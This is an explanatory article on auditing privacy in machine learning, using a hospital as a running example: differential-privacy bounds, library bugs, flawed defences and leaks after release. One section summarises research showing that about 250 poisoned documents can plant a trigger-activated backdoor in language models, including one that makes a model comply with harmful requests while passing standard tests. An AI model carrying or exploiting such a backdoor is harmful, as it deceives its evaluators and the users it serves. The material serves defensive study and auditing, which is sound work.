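At ε = 1, the guarantee allows ten poisoned records to make the behaviour up to about 22,000 times more likely. If the behaviour had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing without poison, its chance could rise to 2.2%. With 14 poisoned records at ε = 1, or two at ε = 8, the guarantee allows any probability up to 100%.

A positive δ makes the limit weaker still. Each replacement adds another δ, and later replacements multiply the ones already added, so the total allowance is

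δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

With the hospital's δ of 0.0005 and an ε of 1, this limit exceeds 100% at nine poisoned records. Gaussian DP gives a tighter limit, because poisoning k records multiplies μ by k. But at a μ of 0.27, which corresponds to an ε of 1 at a δ of 0.00001, ten poisoned records could still raise a one-in-a-million chance to about 2%, and twenty to about 74%.

These are limits on what an attacker could achieve, and real attacks may achieve much less. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which DP-SGD defended well against the poisoning attacks known at the time, but their own experiments show why that result may not hold for newer attacks. Clipping almost completely hid the standard backdoor but not a record they had designed with clipping in mind.

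### How few documents can plant a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than the percentage of training data they make up. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by that percentage, which made large language models look hard to attack because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

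The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these used over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half were models of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or twice that amount per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained the start of an ordinary document, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

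The poisoning attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens, or about 420,000 out of 260 billion. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the data would have had to supply about 600 times as much text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. The amount of clean data had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

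The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could sabotage a current commercial chatbot. Its largest model is small by today's standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment whose trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data.

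Still, the result makes a privacy guarantee look even less useful against sabotage. For k = 250 documents at ε = 1, the factor e^(kε) is about 10^108, so the guarantee offers no meaningful protection against someone who contributes that many, even though it strongly protects the author of a single document.

### Separate criteria for privacy and poisoning

A model can be private but still easy to sabotage. The gibberish documents contained no private information, so a model backdoored with them could pass every privacy test in this field. Resisting poisoning doesn't guarantee privacy either. A defence such as m-Krum, which FedSecurity includes, might reject a malicious hospital's update, but it wouldn't reduce what the honest hospitals' updates reveal.

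The hospital therefore needs two sets of pass criteria, and should decide on both before testing. For privacy, it could require that no attack result contradicts the claimed ε, and that the true positive rate for individual patients stays below a chosen level at a 0.1% false positive rate. It should measure that true positive rate both with and without mislabelled copies of those patients' records.

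For resistance to poisoning, the audit could set limits on how often a planted trigger may work and how much accuracy the model may lose on ordinary patients. It should state the attacker's power as a number of poisoned records or malicious hospitals, since a percentage can make a feasible attack look impossible. The auditors would plant their own backdoors in test versions of the model. This would show how easily the training procedure lets a backdoor in, but not whether someone else had already planted one in the model the hospital plans to release.

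The two goals can also conflict. Secure aggregation, for example, protects patients but prevents the server from inspecting the hospitals' updates for signs of poisoning. The hospitals should run both sets of tests on the same configuration, because passing the privacy tests with secure aggregation on and the poisoning tests with it off doesn't show that either configuration passes both.

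## Which privacy claims have audits overturned?

Audits have disproved published values of ε and found faults in widely used privacy libraries. They have also shown that defences without a proof can leave some records almost completely exposed. When an overturned claim did have a proof, the mathematics was usually sound, but the code did not match it.

### A division in the wrong place

Backpropagation Clipping, published in 2022, is a variant of DP-SGD that clips the values passing through each layer of a network instead of the final gradient. Its code trained an MNIST digit classifier to 98.9% accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21, far better than earlier methods. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited the code in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) and found that the privacy claim was false.

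The auditors first needed a record whose presence would be easy to detect. They tried 25 mislabelled test images, training 1,000 models with each, and kept the image that leaked the most. They used another 2,000 models to choose a loss threshold. Then they discarded all these models so that these choices couldn't bias the final count.

The auditors trained 100,000 models with the chosen image and 100,000 without it. The attack answered "member" for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. If ε were 0.21, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.174% could have a true positive rate of at most about 0.22%, but this one reached 4.9%. The result supported an ε of at least 2.79, with less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of error. The image came from ordinary data, with a wrong label and a pattern added in one corner. The rest of the training set was unmodified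 MNIST, so the leak didn't depend on an artificial dataset.

The audit was much larger than it needed to be. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim at 99% confidence, which would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

The attack showed that the claim was false but not why, so they read the code. Suppose the hospital trains on batches of 100 patients with a clipping threshold of 1. DP-SGD should clip each patient's gradient to length 1 and then divide the sum by 100. One patient can then move the average by at most 0.01, so the noise only has to hide a change of that size. The faulty code in effect divided each gradient by the batch size before clipping it. A gradient of length 100 would shrink to 1, pass through the clipping unchanged, and move the average by 1, but the noise would still be scaled to 0.01. In the MNIST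 experiment, each batch had 4,096 images, so the noise was 4,096 times too small.

Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other DP code. They suggest a check that needs no attack: if one record can change the batch's gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B records can't be longer than B × s. The published code failed this check. It passed with the right amount of noise, but the model became much less accurate. Backpropagation Clipping's developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise.

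### Looking inside privacy libraries

Most developers use a library instead of writing their own DP code, so one fault in a library can affect many systems. Some faults are also common across independent implementations. For example, the Sparse Vector Technique is a method for finding which of many statistics exceed a threshold. Annamalai and colleagues cite manual reviews that found most of the implementations examined weren't differentially private at all.

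In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere and colleagues test DP libraries by inspecting their internal values. Their method relies on the structure of DP algorithms, which should use private data only in certain steps that add noise or make random choices. Everything else, such as the number of loops or the order of operations, should be the same whoever is in the data. For each noisy step, the code declares a sensitivity, the most that one person's record can change the step's input, and uses it to set the amount of noise.

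The method, called Re:cord-play, works as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on a dataset D. At each noisy step, record the input, the settings, the output and the state of the random number generator.
2. Run it again with the same randomness on D′, which differs from D by one record. At each noisy step, record the new input but return the output from the first run.
3. Check that both runs carried out the same steps in the same order, and that any values the developer marked as independent of the data are equal.
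4. Compare the two inputs to each noisy step. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the step adds too little noise.

Both runs receive identical noisy outputs, so the surrounding code should behave the same in each. If it doesn't, private data have reached it some other way.

These checks assume that the noisy steps work correctly. A second version of the method tests steps that a developer doesn't trust. It runs each one many times on its two recorded inputs, estimates how much the step leaks, and combines the estimates into one for the whole algorithm.

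Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 violations in eight of them. The table shows one violation each from seven of those eight.

| Library | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise | Calculates covariance from data it hasn't clipped | Too little noise to hide extreme values |
| Synthcity | Makes a decision using an exact private value | The decision can reveal one person's presence |
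| Diffprivlib | Takes the list of possible outcomes from the data | Reveals whether a rare outcome occurs |
| Private-PGM | Declares too low a sensitivity | Too little noise |
| MOSTLY AI | Counts the privacy cost of two noisy steps only once | The true ε can be twice the reported one |
| Opacus | Sets the expected batch size from the exact number of records | Leaks the size of the dataset, mainly a problem for small ones |
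| dpmm | Takes the range of each column from the data | One extreme value can change the output's range |

The eighth library, SmartNoise SQL, had an accounting error that overstated the privacy loss. This reduces accuracy but doesn't expose anyone, so it isn't a privacy violation.

The SmartNoise fault is easy to miss when reading the code. A function clips the data to a permitted range, saves the result under a new name, and scales the noise to that range. It then calculates the covariance, a measure of how two columns vary together, from the original, unclipped data. Suppose the hospital limits blood pressure to 250, but a clerk enters 15,000 instead of 150. That one record can change the covariance far more than the noise can hide. Re:cord-play detects the fault by comparing the inputs to the noisy step with and without this patient.

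The Synthcity fault is in PrivBayes, a method for generating synthetic data. PrivBayes builds a network of relationships between columns, such as age and blood pressure, and uses a random procedure to choose which relationships to include. Synthcity's code then looks up the exact strength of each chosen relationship in the private data and drops the relationship if its strength is below a threshold. If one patient's record moves the strength across the threshold, the network changes, and no noise hides the change. In the replay, both runs receive the same randomly chosen relationship, so any difference in whether they keep it must come from the private data. The same code has a second fault, which is that its formula for the amount of noise gives zero with certain settings.

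An auditor who attacked only the finished synthetic data could easily miss the first PrivBayes fault. They would need a dataset close enough to the threshold for one record to matter, and would then have to detect that record's effect in a large table of random output, probably over many runs. A successful attack would show only that the algorithm had a fault. Re:cord-play also needs a suitable pair of datasets, but it can then find the fault in two runs and identify the step where it occurred.

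Developers can run these checks automatically whenever they change their code, which is useful because changes can introduce errors. The original research code for Private-PGM had the correct sensitivity, and the error seems to have appeared when somebody moved the algorithm into the library.

A library that passes an audit can still have faults. Re:cord-play checks only the datasets and code paths tried by the developer, who must mark by hand the values that shouldn't change. Cebere and colleagues also stopped testing each algorithm at the first fault, so their list of faults is incomplete. They found nothing wrong in the tested parts of libraries from Google and OpenDP, among others, but they don't treat this as proof that the libraries are correct.

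### When the proof assumes different batches

Code can also work as its developers intended and still not match the proof. The usual ε for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record has the same independent chance of entering each batch. Developers who shuffle the data instead, because equal-sized batches run faster on modern hardware, often still report the ε for Poisson sampling.

The difference matters because Poisson sampling leaves an attacker more uncertain than shuffling does. Suppose the hospital draws 20 batches averaging 100 patients from its 2,000. A given patient has a 36% chance of appearing in none of the batches under Poisson sampling, but appears exactly once under shuffling.

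*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* describes an audit of this mismatch. In its strongest attack, the attacker chooses every gradient. The target's gradient is +1 and all the others are −1, so a batch of B records adds up to −B, or to −B + 2 if it contains the target. If an empty record replaces the target, that batch adds up to −B + 1. Noise hides which batch is different, so the attacker considers every possible batch t and calculates

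Λ = Σₜ Pr[noisy sums | target in batch t] / Σₜ Pr[noisy sums | empty record in batch t].

A high value suggests that the target was in the data. If training makes several passes over the data, the attacker multiplies the ratios from each pass.

The researchers tested 101 combinations of settings from two published studies, one on image classifiers and one on language models. In about two-thirds of the combinations, the measured ε was well above the stated ε. The table shows the largest gap for each dataset.

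| Dataset | Type of data | Stated ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Images | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 | Images | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 | Text | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| QNLI | Text | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Persona-Chat | Text | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI | Text | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The image study disclosed that it shuffled the data but calculated ε as if it had used Poisson sampling. The language model study didn't mention shuffling, but its code used a standard data loader that shuffles.

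The researchers got these figures by attacking a simplified algorithm, not the published models. It used the same noise, number of batches and number of passes, but no neural network. This is enough to challenge the stated guarantees, because DP has to hold whatever the gradients are. The researchers also chose the best threshold after seeing the scores, which can inflate a result. However, with enough observations their results matched a lower bound that Chua and colleagues had derived mathematically, so that choice alone doesn't explain the gap.

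In tests on real networks, the result depended on the attacker. One test audited a small classifier trained on Fashion-MNIST with a stated ε of 1. An attacker who could insert the target's gradient and one other gradient in nearly every batch produced a measured ε of 3.46 with batches of 100 records, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. An attacker who could insert only the target's gradient never produced a measured ε above the stated value, even with small batches. Earlier audits of Poisson sampling had come close to the true ε with this weaker attacker, so an auditor could reasonably have chosen it and missed the problem.

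Some programs don't shuffle the data properly. To save memory, they may shuffle only one section at a time. On a dataset of 10,000 records with a stated ε of 0.1, shuffling in sections of 1,000 raised the measured ε from 0.09 to 0.29. Another mistake is to divide the data into batches and then shuffle the batches, so the same records always stay together. This raised the measured ε to 1.00, ten times the stated value. The researchers found this order in 290 files on GitHub and the correct order in about 10,800. The files were for training without DP, where the mistake does less harm, but developers often build private training on top of existing code.

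The hospital can avoid the mismatch by using Poisson sampling, since 2,000 records easily fit in memory. For larger datasets, developers may have to choose between slower training and an unproven ε.

### Defences that were never proved

Some developers make no claim about ε for their defences, but argue that these stop realistic attacks and reduce accuracy less than DP-SGD does. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, tested five such defences and found that earlier evaluations had greatly understated how much they leaked.

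One reason was that evaluators averaged attack success over all records. Aerni and colleagues give the example of a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person is in the data and reveals nothing about anyone else. If an evaluator attacks every record in a dataset of size n, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most about 1/n, so the defence looks better as the dataset grows even though that person has no privacy.

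With ordinary training, too, an average can hide the risk to the most exposed examples. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the risk to each photograph separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) recognised the most exposed photograph as training data in 99.9% of the models trained on it, compared with an average of 4% across all photographs. The most exposed photographs included images of a boat on land, an aeroplane without wings and people labelled "truck".

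Few auditors can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues propose a cheaper procedure:

1. Create 500 canaries that imitate the most exposed records. Photographs with random wrong labels work well against many defences.
2. Train 64 models with the defence. Put each canary in half of them, and include the other 49,500 photographs in all of them.
3. Attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models and adapting the attack to the defence.
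4. Report the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate for the canaries only.
5. Compare the result with DP-SGD tuned to a similar accuracy.

The choice of canaries affects an audit's result. In the undefended models, the attack identified 63% of the 500 most exposed real photographs, compared with 99.9% for the most exposed one, because the risk falls quickly down the ranking. Mislabelled canaries gave a result close to that for the most exposed photograph.

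The attack and the canaries also have to suit the defence. HAMP hides a model's confidence by replacing its scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. LiRA relies on the original scores, so it finds little. Aerni and colleagues instead gave the model 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each photograph. The pattern of correct labels revealed whether the photograph was in the training data.

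SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns to imitate their predictions, using for each record only the models that weren't trained on it. Its developers proved that these predictions leak nothing about a record if an attacker asks only about that record. But suppose two patients have nearly identical records and one lists the wrong outcome. Models trained on that record will tend to predict the wrong outcome for the other patient too, and the final model can learn it from them. Aerni and colleagues therefore used mislabelled photographs with duplicates as canaries.

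The table compares the usual evaluation, which runs LiRA on ordinary photographs, with the new procedure. SimCLR and MoCo are two versions of one defence.

| Defence | How it works | Members caught, usual evaluation | Canaries caught, new procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| HAMP | Hides confidence scores | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | Keeps training loss from falling too low | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
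| SELENA | Learns from models that haven't seen the record | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| SimCLR | Learns mostly without labels | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| MoCo | Learns mostly without labels | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
| DFKD | Trains the final model on synthetic images | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | Clips gradients and adds noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | Clips gradients and adds noise | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |

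DFKD looked like the best of the unproved defences in the usual evaluation but was among the worst in the new one. Its final model is trained only on synthetic images. In some earlier studies, researchers had argued that such methods protect privacy because the synthetic images don't look like the originals. The hospital should be just as cautious about a vendor who makes that argument for synthetic patient records.

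DP-SGD gave the best protection even though it had almost no formal guarantee. Its ε was above 3,000 in the version with more noise and above 100 million in the version with less. Earlier evaluations did not show this because they compared new defences with DP-SGD models that had a moderate ε and low accuracy. But when Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise further to reach 91.8% accuracy, the attack identified 63.2% of canaries.

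The study used only CIFAR-10, so the ranking could differ for medical records. Its comparison may also favour DP-SGD, because the researchers knew of no adapted attack on the final model that did better than LiRA, and a future attack could raise the DP-SGD figures. The table's figures for SimCLR and MoCo are for an attacker who can access the part of the network trained without labels, which a company might not release.

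### Corrections to the corrected method

Later researchers agree that averages hide the most exposed people, but have found problems with the methods for measuring individual risk. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that the usual way of training shadow models can exaggerate that risk.

Researchers normally train each shadow model on a random half of one fixed dataset. Any two models therefore share many records and behave more alike than models trained on completely new data. Their scores vary too little, which makes the scores with and without a record look easier to tell apart. Training on halves reduces the part of the variance that comes from the choice of records to about half what it should be.

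Suppose the hospital measures an AUC of 0.92 for a patient this way. If all the variation came from the choice of records, the corrected AUC would be about 0.84. This simple correction can lower the AUC too much, because some variation usually comes from other sources, such as random starting weights. Jälkö and colleagues also offer a more precise correction, which requires training models on different shares of the data.

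The 20,000 CIFAR-10 models were each trained on a random half of one dataset, and Knolle and colleagues trained their models on medical records the same way. Both studies may therefore overstate the risk from an attacker who doesn't know the rest of the data. This possible overstatement matters less when testing a differential privacy guarantee, which already assumes that the attacker knows every other record.

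The second problem is that researchers often combine the scores for many records and apply one threshold to all of them. A combined false positive rate of 0.1% across 1,000 patients could mean 0.1% for each patient, or 10% for ten patients and zero for the rest. Jälkö and colleagues show that this can change which defence appears more private. They recommend first converting each score to its position among the scores that record would be expected to get if it were not in the training data. The same threshold then gives roughly the same false positive rate for every record.

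Aerni and colleagues also combined scores across their canaries, so this correction could change their exact figures and the ranking of defences with similar results. It is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between DP-SGD (2.7%) and DFKD (72.2%).

The choice of attack adds further uncertainty. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports that different attacks give conflicting results and that these results vary with randomness in the attack. Combining several attacks produced a stronger one.

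## How can a system pass an audit and still leak after release?

A system can pass an audit and still leak if the simulated attacker was weaker than a real one, or if a defence stops the tested attack but not others. It can also leak if the developer changed it after the audit, if information escapes by a route that nobody tested, or if the developer cheated.

### Attackers who see or control too little

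An audit of only the final model can miss a leak that an attacker who watched training would find. At a proved ε of 8, Nasr and colleagues' empirical ε fell from 5.8 to about 1.6 when the attacker could no longer insert gradients or see the intermediate models. If the hospital passed an audit of its final model and later published its intermediate models, the audit result would no longer apply, even though the training hadn't changed.

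Some of this gap may reflect real protection. Modi and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that hiding the intermediate models can make training much more private in some settings. But later attacks on the final model alone came close to the proved value, so weak attacks probably explain part of the gap too. To find out how much, the hospital would need a stronger attack or a proof that covers attackers who see only the final model.

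The choice of inserted record can matter just as much. Modi and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proved ε of 10, training 200 models with each inserted record and 200 without it. The empirical ε was 0.47 for a photograph with a random wrong label and 2.93 for a ClipBKD record, which is designed to stay detectable after clipping.

Ordinary records also differ. In another test, they coloured the MNIST digits so that three-quarters of each class had one colour and a quarter had the other. Inserting a digit with the common colour gave an empirical ε of 0.04, and inserting one with the rarer colour gave 1.1. An auditor who tested only a typical patient could approve a model that exposes patients from a small group. (These figures use the best threshold chosen afterwards and the Gaussian formula, so they are estimates, not valid lower bounds.)

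The hospital's auditors can reduce this doubt by running two tests. In one, the attacker has all the access the proof allows, which is the best way to find faults in the code. In the other, the attacker has only the access outsiders will have, and the inserted records include those of unusual patients. The auditors should also keep their shadow models so they can try new attacks on the released model without retraining everything.

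### A filter that removes likely canaries

Modi and colleagues asked whether developers could lower the empirical ε of DP-SGD without changing the proven ε. After each pass through the data, their added filter scores every record, usually by the largest number in its gradient, and permanently removes the highest-scoring records in each class. Canaries tend to score highly because they look different from the other records. Removing five records per class after each of 100 passes discarded 8% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

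The privacy proof still holds when records are removed in this way, even though one patient's record could affect which other patients stay in the data. This is because each score depends only on the record itself and the current model, which already contains noise. Suppose four patients have scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, and the filter removes the top two, leaving 5 and 3. With a fifth patient who scores 8, the filter removes 9 and 8, leaving 7, 5 and 3. The two filtered datasets still differ by only one record, so the usual accounting applies to the next step. If the scores depended on the average of the whole dataset, one patient could change everybody's score and the argument would fail.

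The filter greatly reduced the empirical ε. The table gives the results for MNIST at a proved ε of 10.

| Inserted record | Empirical ε without the filter | Empirical ε with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 3.71 | 0 |
| ClipBKD record | 3.46 | 0 |
| Image altered to make the model predict another class | 3.03 | 0 |
| Image with a random wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 |

On CIFAR-10, the last three types of record all gave 0.07 or less with the filter. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points in 24 of the 25 combinations of dataset, model and ε. The exception was a combination using shopping records, where it fell from 87.7% to 83.1%.

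The filter also resisted the attack that Aerni and colleagues designed for the confidence-hiding defence HAMP. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attack identified 0.95% of canaries when the filter was used without DP noise, compared with 28.5% against HAMP.

Modi and colleagues suggest that the empirical ε could be low because the filtered algorithm leaks much less than its proof allows, or because current audits miss some of the leakage. The first explanation is plausible for a record that the filter removes early, because the model stops learning from it. But these audits measure leakage by looking for traces of a canary, and the filter removes records that look like canaries. A result near zero may therefore be poor evidence about leakage from the 90% of records that stay in the data.

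The audits were also too small for an empirical ε of 0 to be strong evidence of privacy. When the researchers chose the threshold on separate models and used the direct formula, even the unfiltered MNIST model had an empirical ε of only 0.07 to 0.67, depending on how many models they set aside. On CIFAR-10, three tests with a blank canary and apparently the same filter settings gave 0, 0.36 and 0.43.

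### Trying to get past the filter

Modi and colleagues tried to design a canary that the filter would miss. They took a digit, gave it a wrong label and adjusted its pixels in small steps. The adjustments were meant to make the untrained model more likely to predict the wrong label, while keeping the digit's score below the level at which the filter would remove it.

The adjusted digits stayed in the data longer, up to about 17 passes on average instead of 6, but the filter always removed them before training ended. The one that lasted longest was also harder to detect even without the filter, giving an empirical ε of 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the original digit. With the filter, it gave zero and the original gave 0.65.

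This is some evidence for the filter, but the people who designed the defence tried only one method. As a shortcut, they also judged each canary by the untrained model, because calculating its effect on the final model would have meant tracking the whole of training. Other defences seemed effective until researchers adapted their attacks to them.

An attacker who controls gradients can do much better, and can even use the filter to increase leakage. In one test, the attacker knew the filter's settings and inserted 500 gradients pointing in one direction and 600 slightly smaller ones pointing in the opposite direction. Without the filter, the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the 500 larger gradients, so the other 600 were no longer cancelled and changed the model. The empirical ε for the whole group rose from 4.4 to 27.3. This doesn't contradict the proved ε of 10, which covers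 only a single record. Modi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the attack with ordinary inserted records, because they couldn't control the size of the gradients well enough.

Removing the most exposed records may also expose others, which researchers call the privacy onion effect. Modi and colleagues trained 1,000 filtered MNIST models, half of them with a blank canary, and recorded the loss on every ordinary training digit. No digit had an empirical ε as high as the canary's without the filter, and when they chose the threshold on separate models, the highest ε for any digit was zero.

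This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as described, only the canary varied between the models, and the ordinary digits were always in the training data. The test can therefore show whether the loss on a digit reveals the canary, but not whether the model reveals the digit.

A better test would vary the real records. The hospital could train filtered models on random halves of its patients and measure the risk to each patient, as Knolle and colleagues did for ordinary medical models. It could also invite an outside team to attack the filter. The most convincing evidence would be a proof that the filtered algorithm leaks less to an attacker who sees only the final model. Modi and colleagues hope that results like theirs will encourage theorists to look for such a proof. Until someone finds one, the hospital can guarantee only the proved ε of 10, which is very weak.

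The filter also disadvantages unusual patients. In the test with coloured digits, it removed every digit with the rarer colour when they made up 0.5% of a class, and 21% to 28% of them when they made up 5%. A hospital might protect its rarest patients this way, but its model would learn little about how to treat people like them.

### Repeated releases

Most developers update their models after release, and an attacker who kept the old version can compare it with the new one. Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) show in *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* that this comparison can reveal more about the training data than the latest version alone. They start with the simplest kind of model, an average.

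Suppose the hospital admits ten patients every quarter and publishes the average age of all its patients so far. After four quarters the average is 60, and after five it is 60.6. Anyone can work out that the ages of the ten newest patients add up to 50 × 60.6 − 40 × 60 = 630, so their average age is 63. An attacker looking for someone admitted in the fifth quarter can now study an average taken over ten patients instead of fifty.

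Later releases don't undo this. As the hospital admits more patients, each patient has less effect on the latest average, but the attacker can still compare the fourth and fifth averages. Michel and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, the power of the best attack depends on how many records arrived together and how unusual the target is, not on how many releases came before or after.

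The same idea works on trained models. If attackers have the weights of both versions, they can check whether the weights moved in the direction the target's gradient would have pushed them. If they can only query the models, they can check how much the loss on the target fell between the two versions.

Michel and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Fashion-MNIST using DP-SGD, with an ε of 8. They split the training into 2, 5 or 10 phases, each with new data, and released the model after each phase. As the number of releases grew, only the attack that compared weights kept giving a lower bound on ε above zero. The bound from LiRA, which they ran on the last release alone, eventually fell to zero. The bounds are valid at 98% confidence because the researchers chose their thresholds on separate runs and corrected for trying 99 thresholds.

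The attack works best when the attacker knows which update included the target's data and has the versions from just before and just after it. An insurer might know the quarter from a customer's admission date. The comparison is less clear if the record stays in the training data for later updates, or if the training method combines gradients from several steps, as many do. Records the researchers inserted in later phases gave higher bounds, so an auditor who tests only the first update could miss the worst leak.

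In this experiment, each record was used in only one phase, so the guarantee of ε = 8 covered all the releases together. If the hospital retrained on all its patients every quarter, the guarantee for one release would not cover all of them, because each release would reveal a little more about the same people. The simplest rule for calculating the combined guarantee is to add the values of ε. Four releases at ε = 1 give ε = 4 for the year, which raises the limit on an attacker's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate from 2.7% to about 55%.

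More precise accounting gives a smaller total ε. If each release satisfies Gaussian DP with a μ of 0.27, four releases together have a μ of 0.54, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.2 at a δ of 0.00001. This is still more than twice the ε for one release.

Before its first release, the hospital should therefore estimate how many releases it will make and calculate one guarantee that covers them all. Its auditors should repeat the test at every update, with new canaries in the new data and access to all the earlier versions.

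### Fine-tuning and retrieval

Other people may also change the model. Suppose a second hospital fine-tunes it without DP on data from 300 of its own patients. The original patients keep their protection, because further processing that doesn't use their data can't weaken a DP guarantee. Cebere and colleagues call this "immunity to post-processing".

The 300 new patients have no such protection. Anyone can compare the fine-tuned model with the public original, and the difference comes entirely from the second hospital's training. The first hospital's audit does not cover this risk, so the second hospital needs its own DP guarantee and its own audit.

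Retrieval can expose private documents that the model was never trained on. A hospital chatbot might search patients' letters for passages relevant to a question and add them to the language model's prompt. Because the letters were never in the training data, neither a DP guarantee for training nor an attack on the weights covers them. If the search software doesn't check who is asking, the chatbot could quote one patient's letter to another patient.

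To test for this, auditors have to attack the complete system. They could add letters from invented patients, then ask about those patients from accounts that shouldn't have access. The hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the search software, the permissions or the kinds of document it includes, because any of these changes could cause a new leak even if the model stays the same.

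### Logs and shared facts

A privacy guarantee covers only the outputs included in its proof. The hospital could train its model with a correct ε of 1 and then send a software supplier an error log that contains a patient's entire record. Attacking the model would never reveal this leak. To find it, an engineer would have to list everything the training system produces, including logs, saved checkpoints and performance reports, and check who can see each item.

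Choosing between models can also leak private information. If the hospital trains 50 models on the same patients and releases the most accurate, the choice also depends on the patients' data, and privacy accounting for only the chosen model's training run doesn't cover the leakage from that choice.

The guarantee may also cover only single records when a secret appears in several. Suppose four members of a family are in the training data, and all their records mention the same inherited mutation. If any one record is removed, the model can still learn about the mutation from the other three. If ε is 1 for each patient, the guarantee for the whole family weakens to ε = 4. An audit that inserts one record at a time doesn't measure this risk.

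Auditors can insert groups of related records instead, and the results can differ greatly. Modi and colleagues' filter reduced the empirical ε to zero for a single mislabelled photograph, but only from 3.5 to 2.7 for a group of 500 inserted together. The hospital could protect families by calculating its guarantee for whole households, which would require more noise.

The model can reveal facts about people who aren't in its training data. If it learns that workers at a certain factory often develop the heart disease, it reveals something about every worker there, including those who were never patients. Differential privacy allows this, because the model would have learned the same thing without any one of the patients. A membership test checks only whether a person's record was in the training data, so the hospital has to decide for itself whether it is willing to publish such a pattern.

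### Dishonest audits

A developer who audits its own system chooses the attack, the canaries and the results it publishes. It could use a weak attack, omit a strong attack that succeeded from its report, or release a different model from the one it tested.

An independent auditor can prevent much of this by choosing the attacks and canaries and setting the pass criteria in advance. The auditor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the tested weights, which is a short code that changes if the weights change. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that it is the one the auditor tested.

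An auditor who can only submit datasets and examine the models that come back can't rule out deliberate cheating. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves this under a standard cryptographic assumption. For any private training algorithm, there is another that reveals the data to someone with a secret key, and no such auditor could tell the two apart with a realistic amount of computing. These audits can still help find accidental bugs, which nobody has designed to escape detection. But auditors who don't trust the developer need evidence about the training itself.

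### Proving that training followed the rules

A zero-knowledge proof can provide that evidence. It convinces someone that a calculation was correct without revealing the data used in it. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, developed one for DP-SGD, which would let a hospital prove how it trained its model without showing the auditor the model or any patient records. It works as follows:

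1. The hospital announces the ε and δ it intends to achieve, and agrees with the auditor on the training settings, such as the clipping threshold, the noise and the number of steps.
2. The hospital commits to its dataset by sending the auditor a cryptographic code. The code reveals nothing about the data, but the hospital can't change the data afterwards without the auditor noticing.
3. The two sides create a random seed together. The hospital commits to a secret random number, the auditor replies with another, and the hospital combines them.
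4. The hospital trains the model and proves that it sampled the data, clipped the gradients, added the noise and updated the weights as agreed, using the committed data and the seed.

The shared seed stops the hospital from training repeatedly and keeping whichever run had the most convenient noise. The auditor never learns the seed because anyone who knew it could compute the noise and subtract it.

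A proof of training, unlike an attack, supports the upper limit the hospital claims, as long as the privacy analysis of the agreed algorithm is right. It also rules out a range of code faults, including ones no attack has found.

The main drawback is the time the proof takes. Shamsabadi and colleagues needed about 100 hours to prove the training of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 91% accuracy and an ε of 0.55. A classifier with 80% accuracy and an ε of 0.18 took four hours. Both were logistic regressions trained on features from a larger network pretrained on public images. Proving the training of the whole network would have taken far longer.

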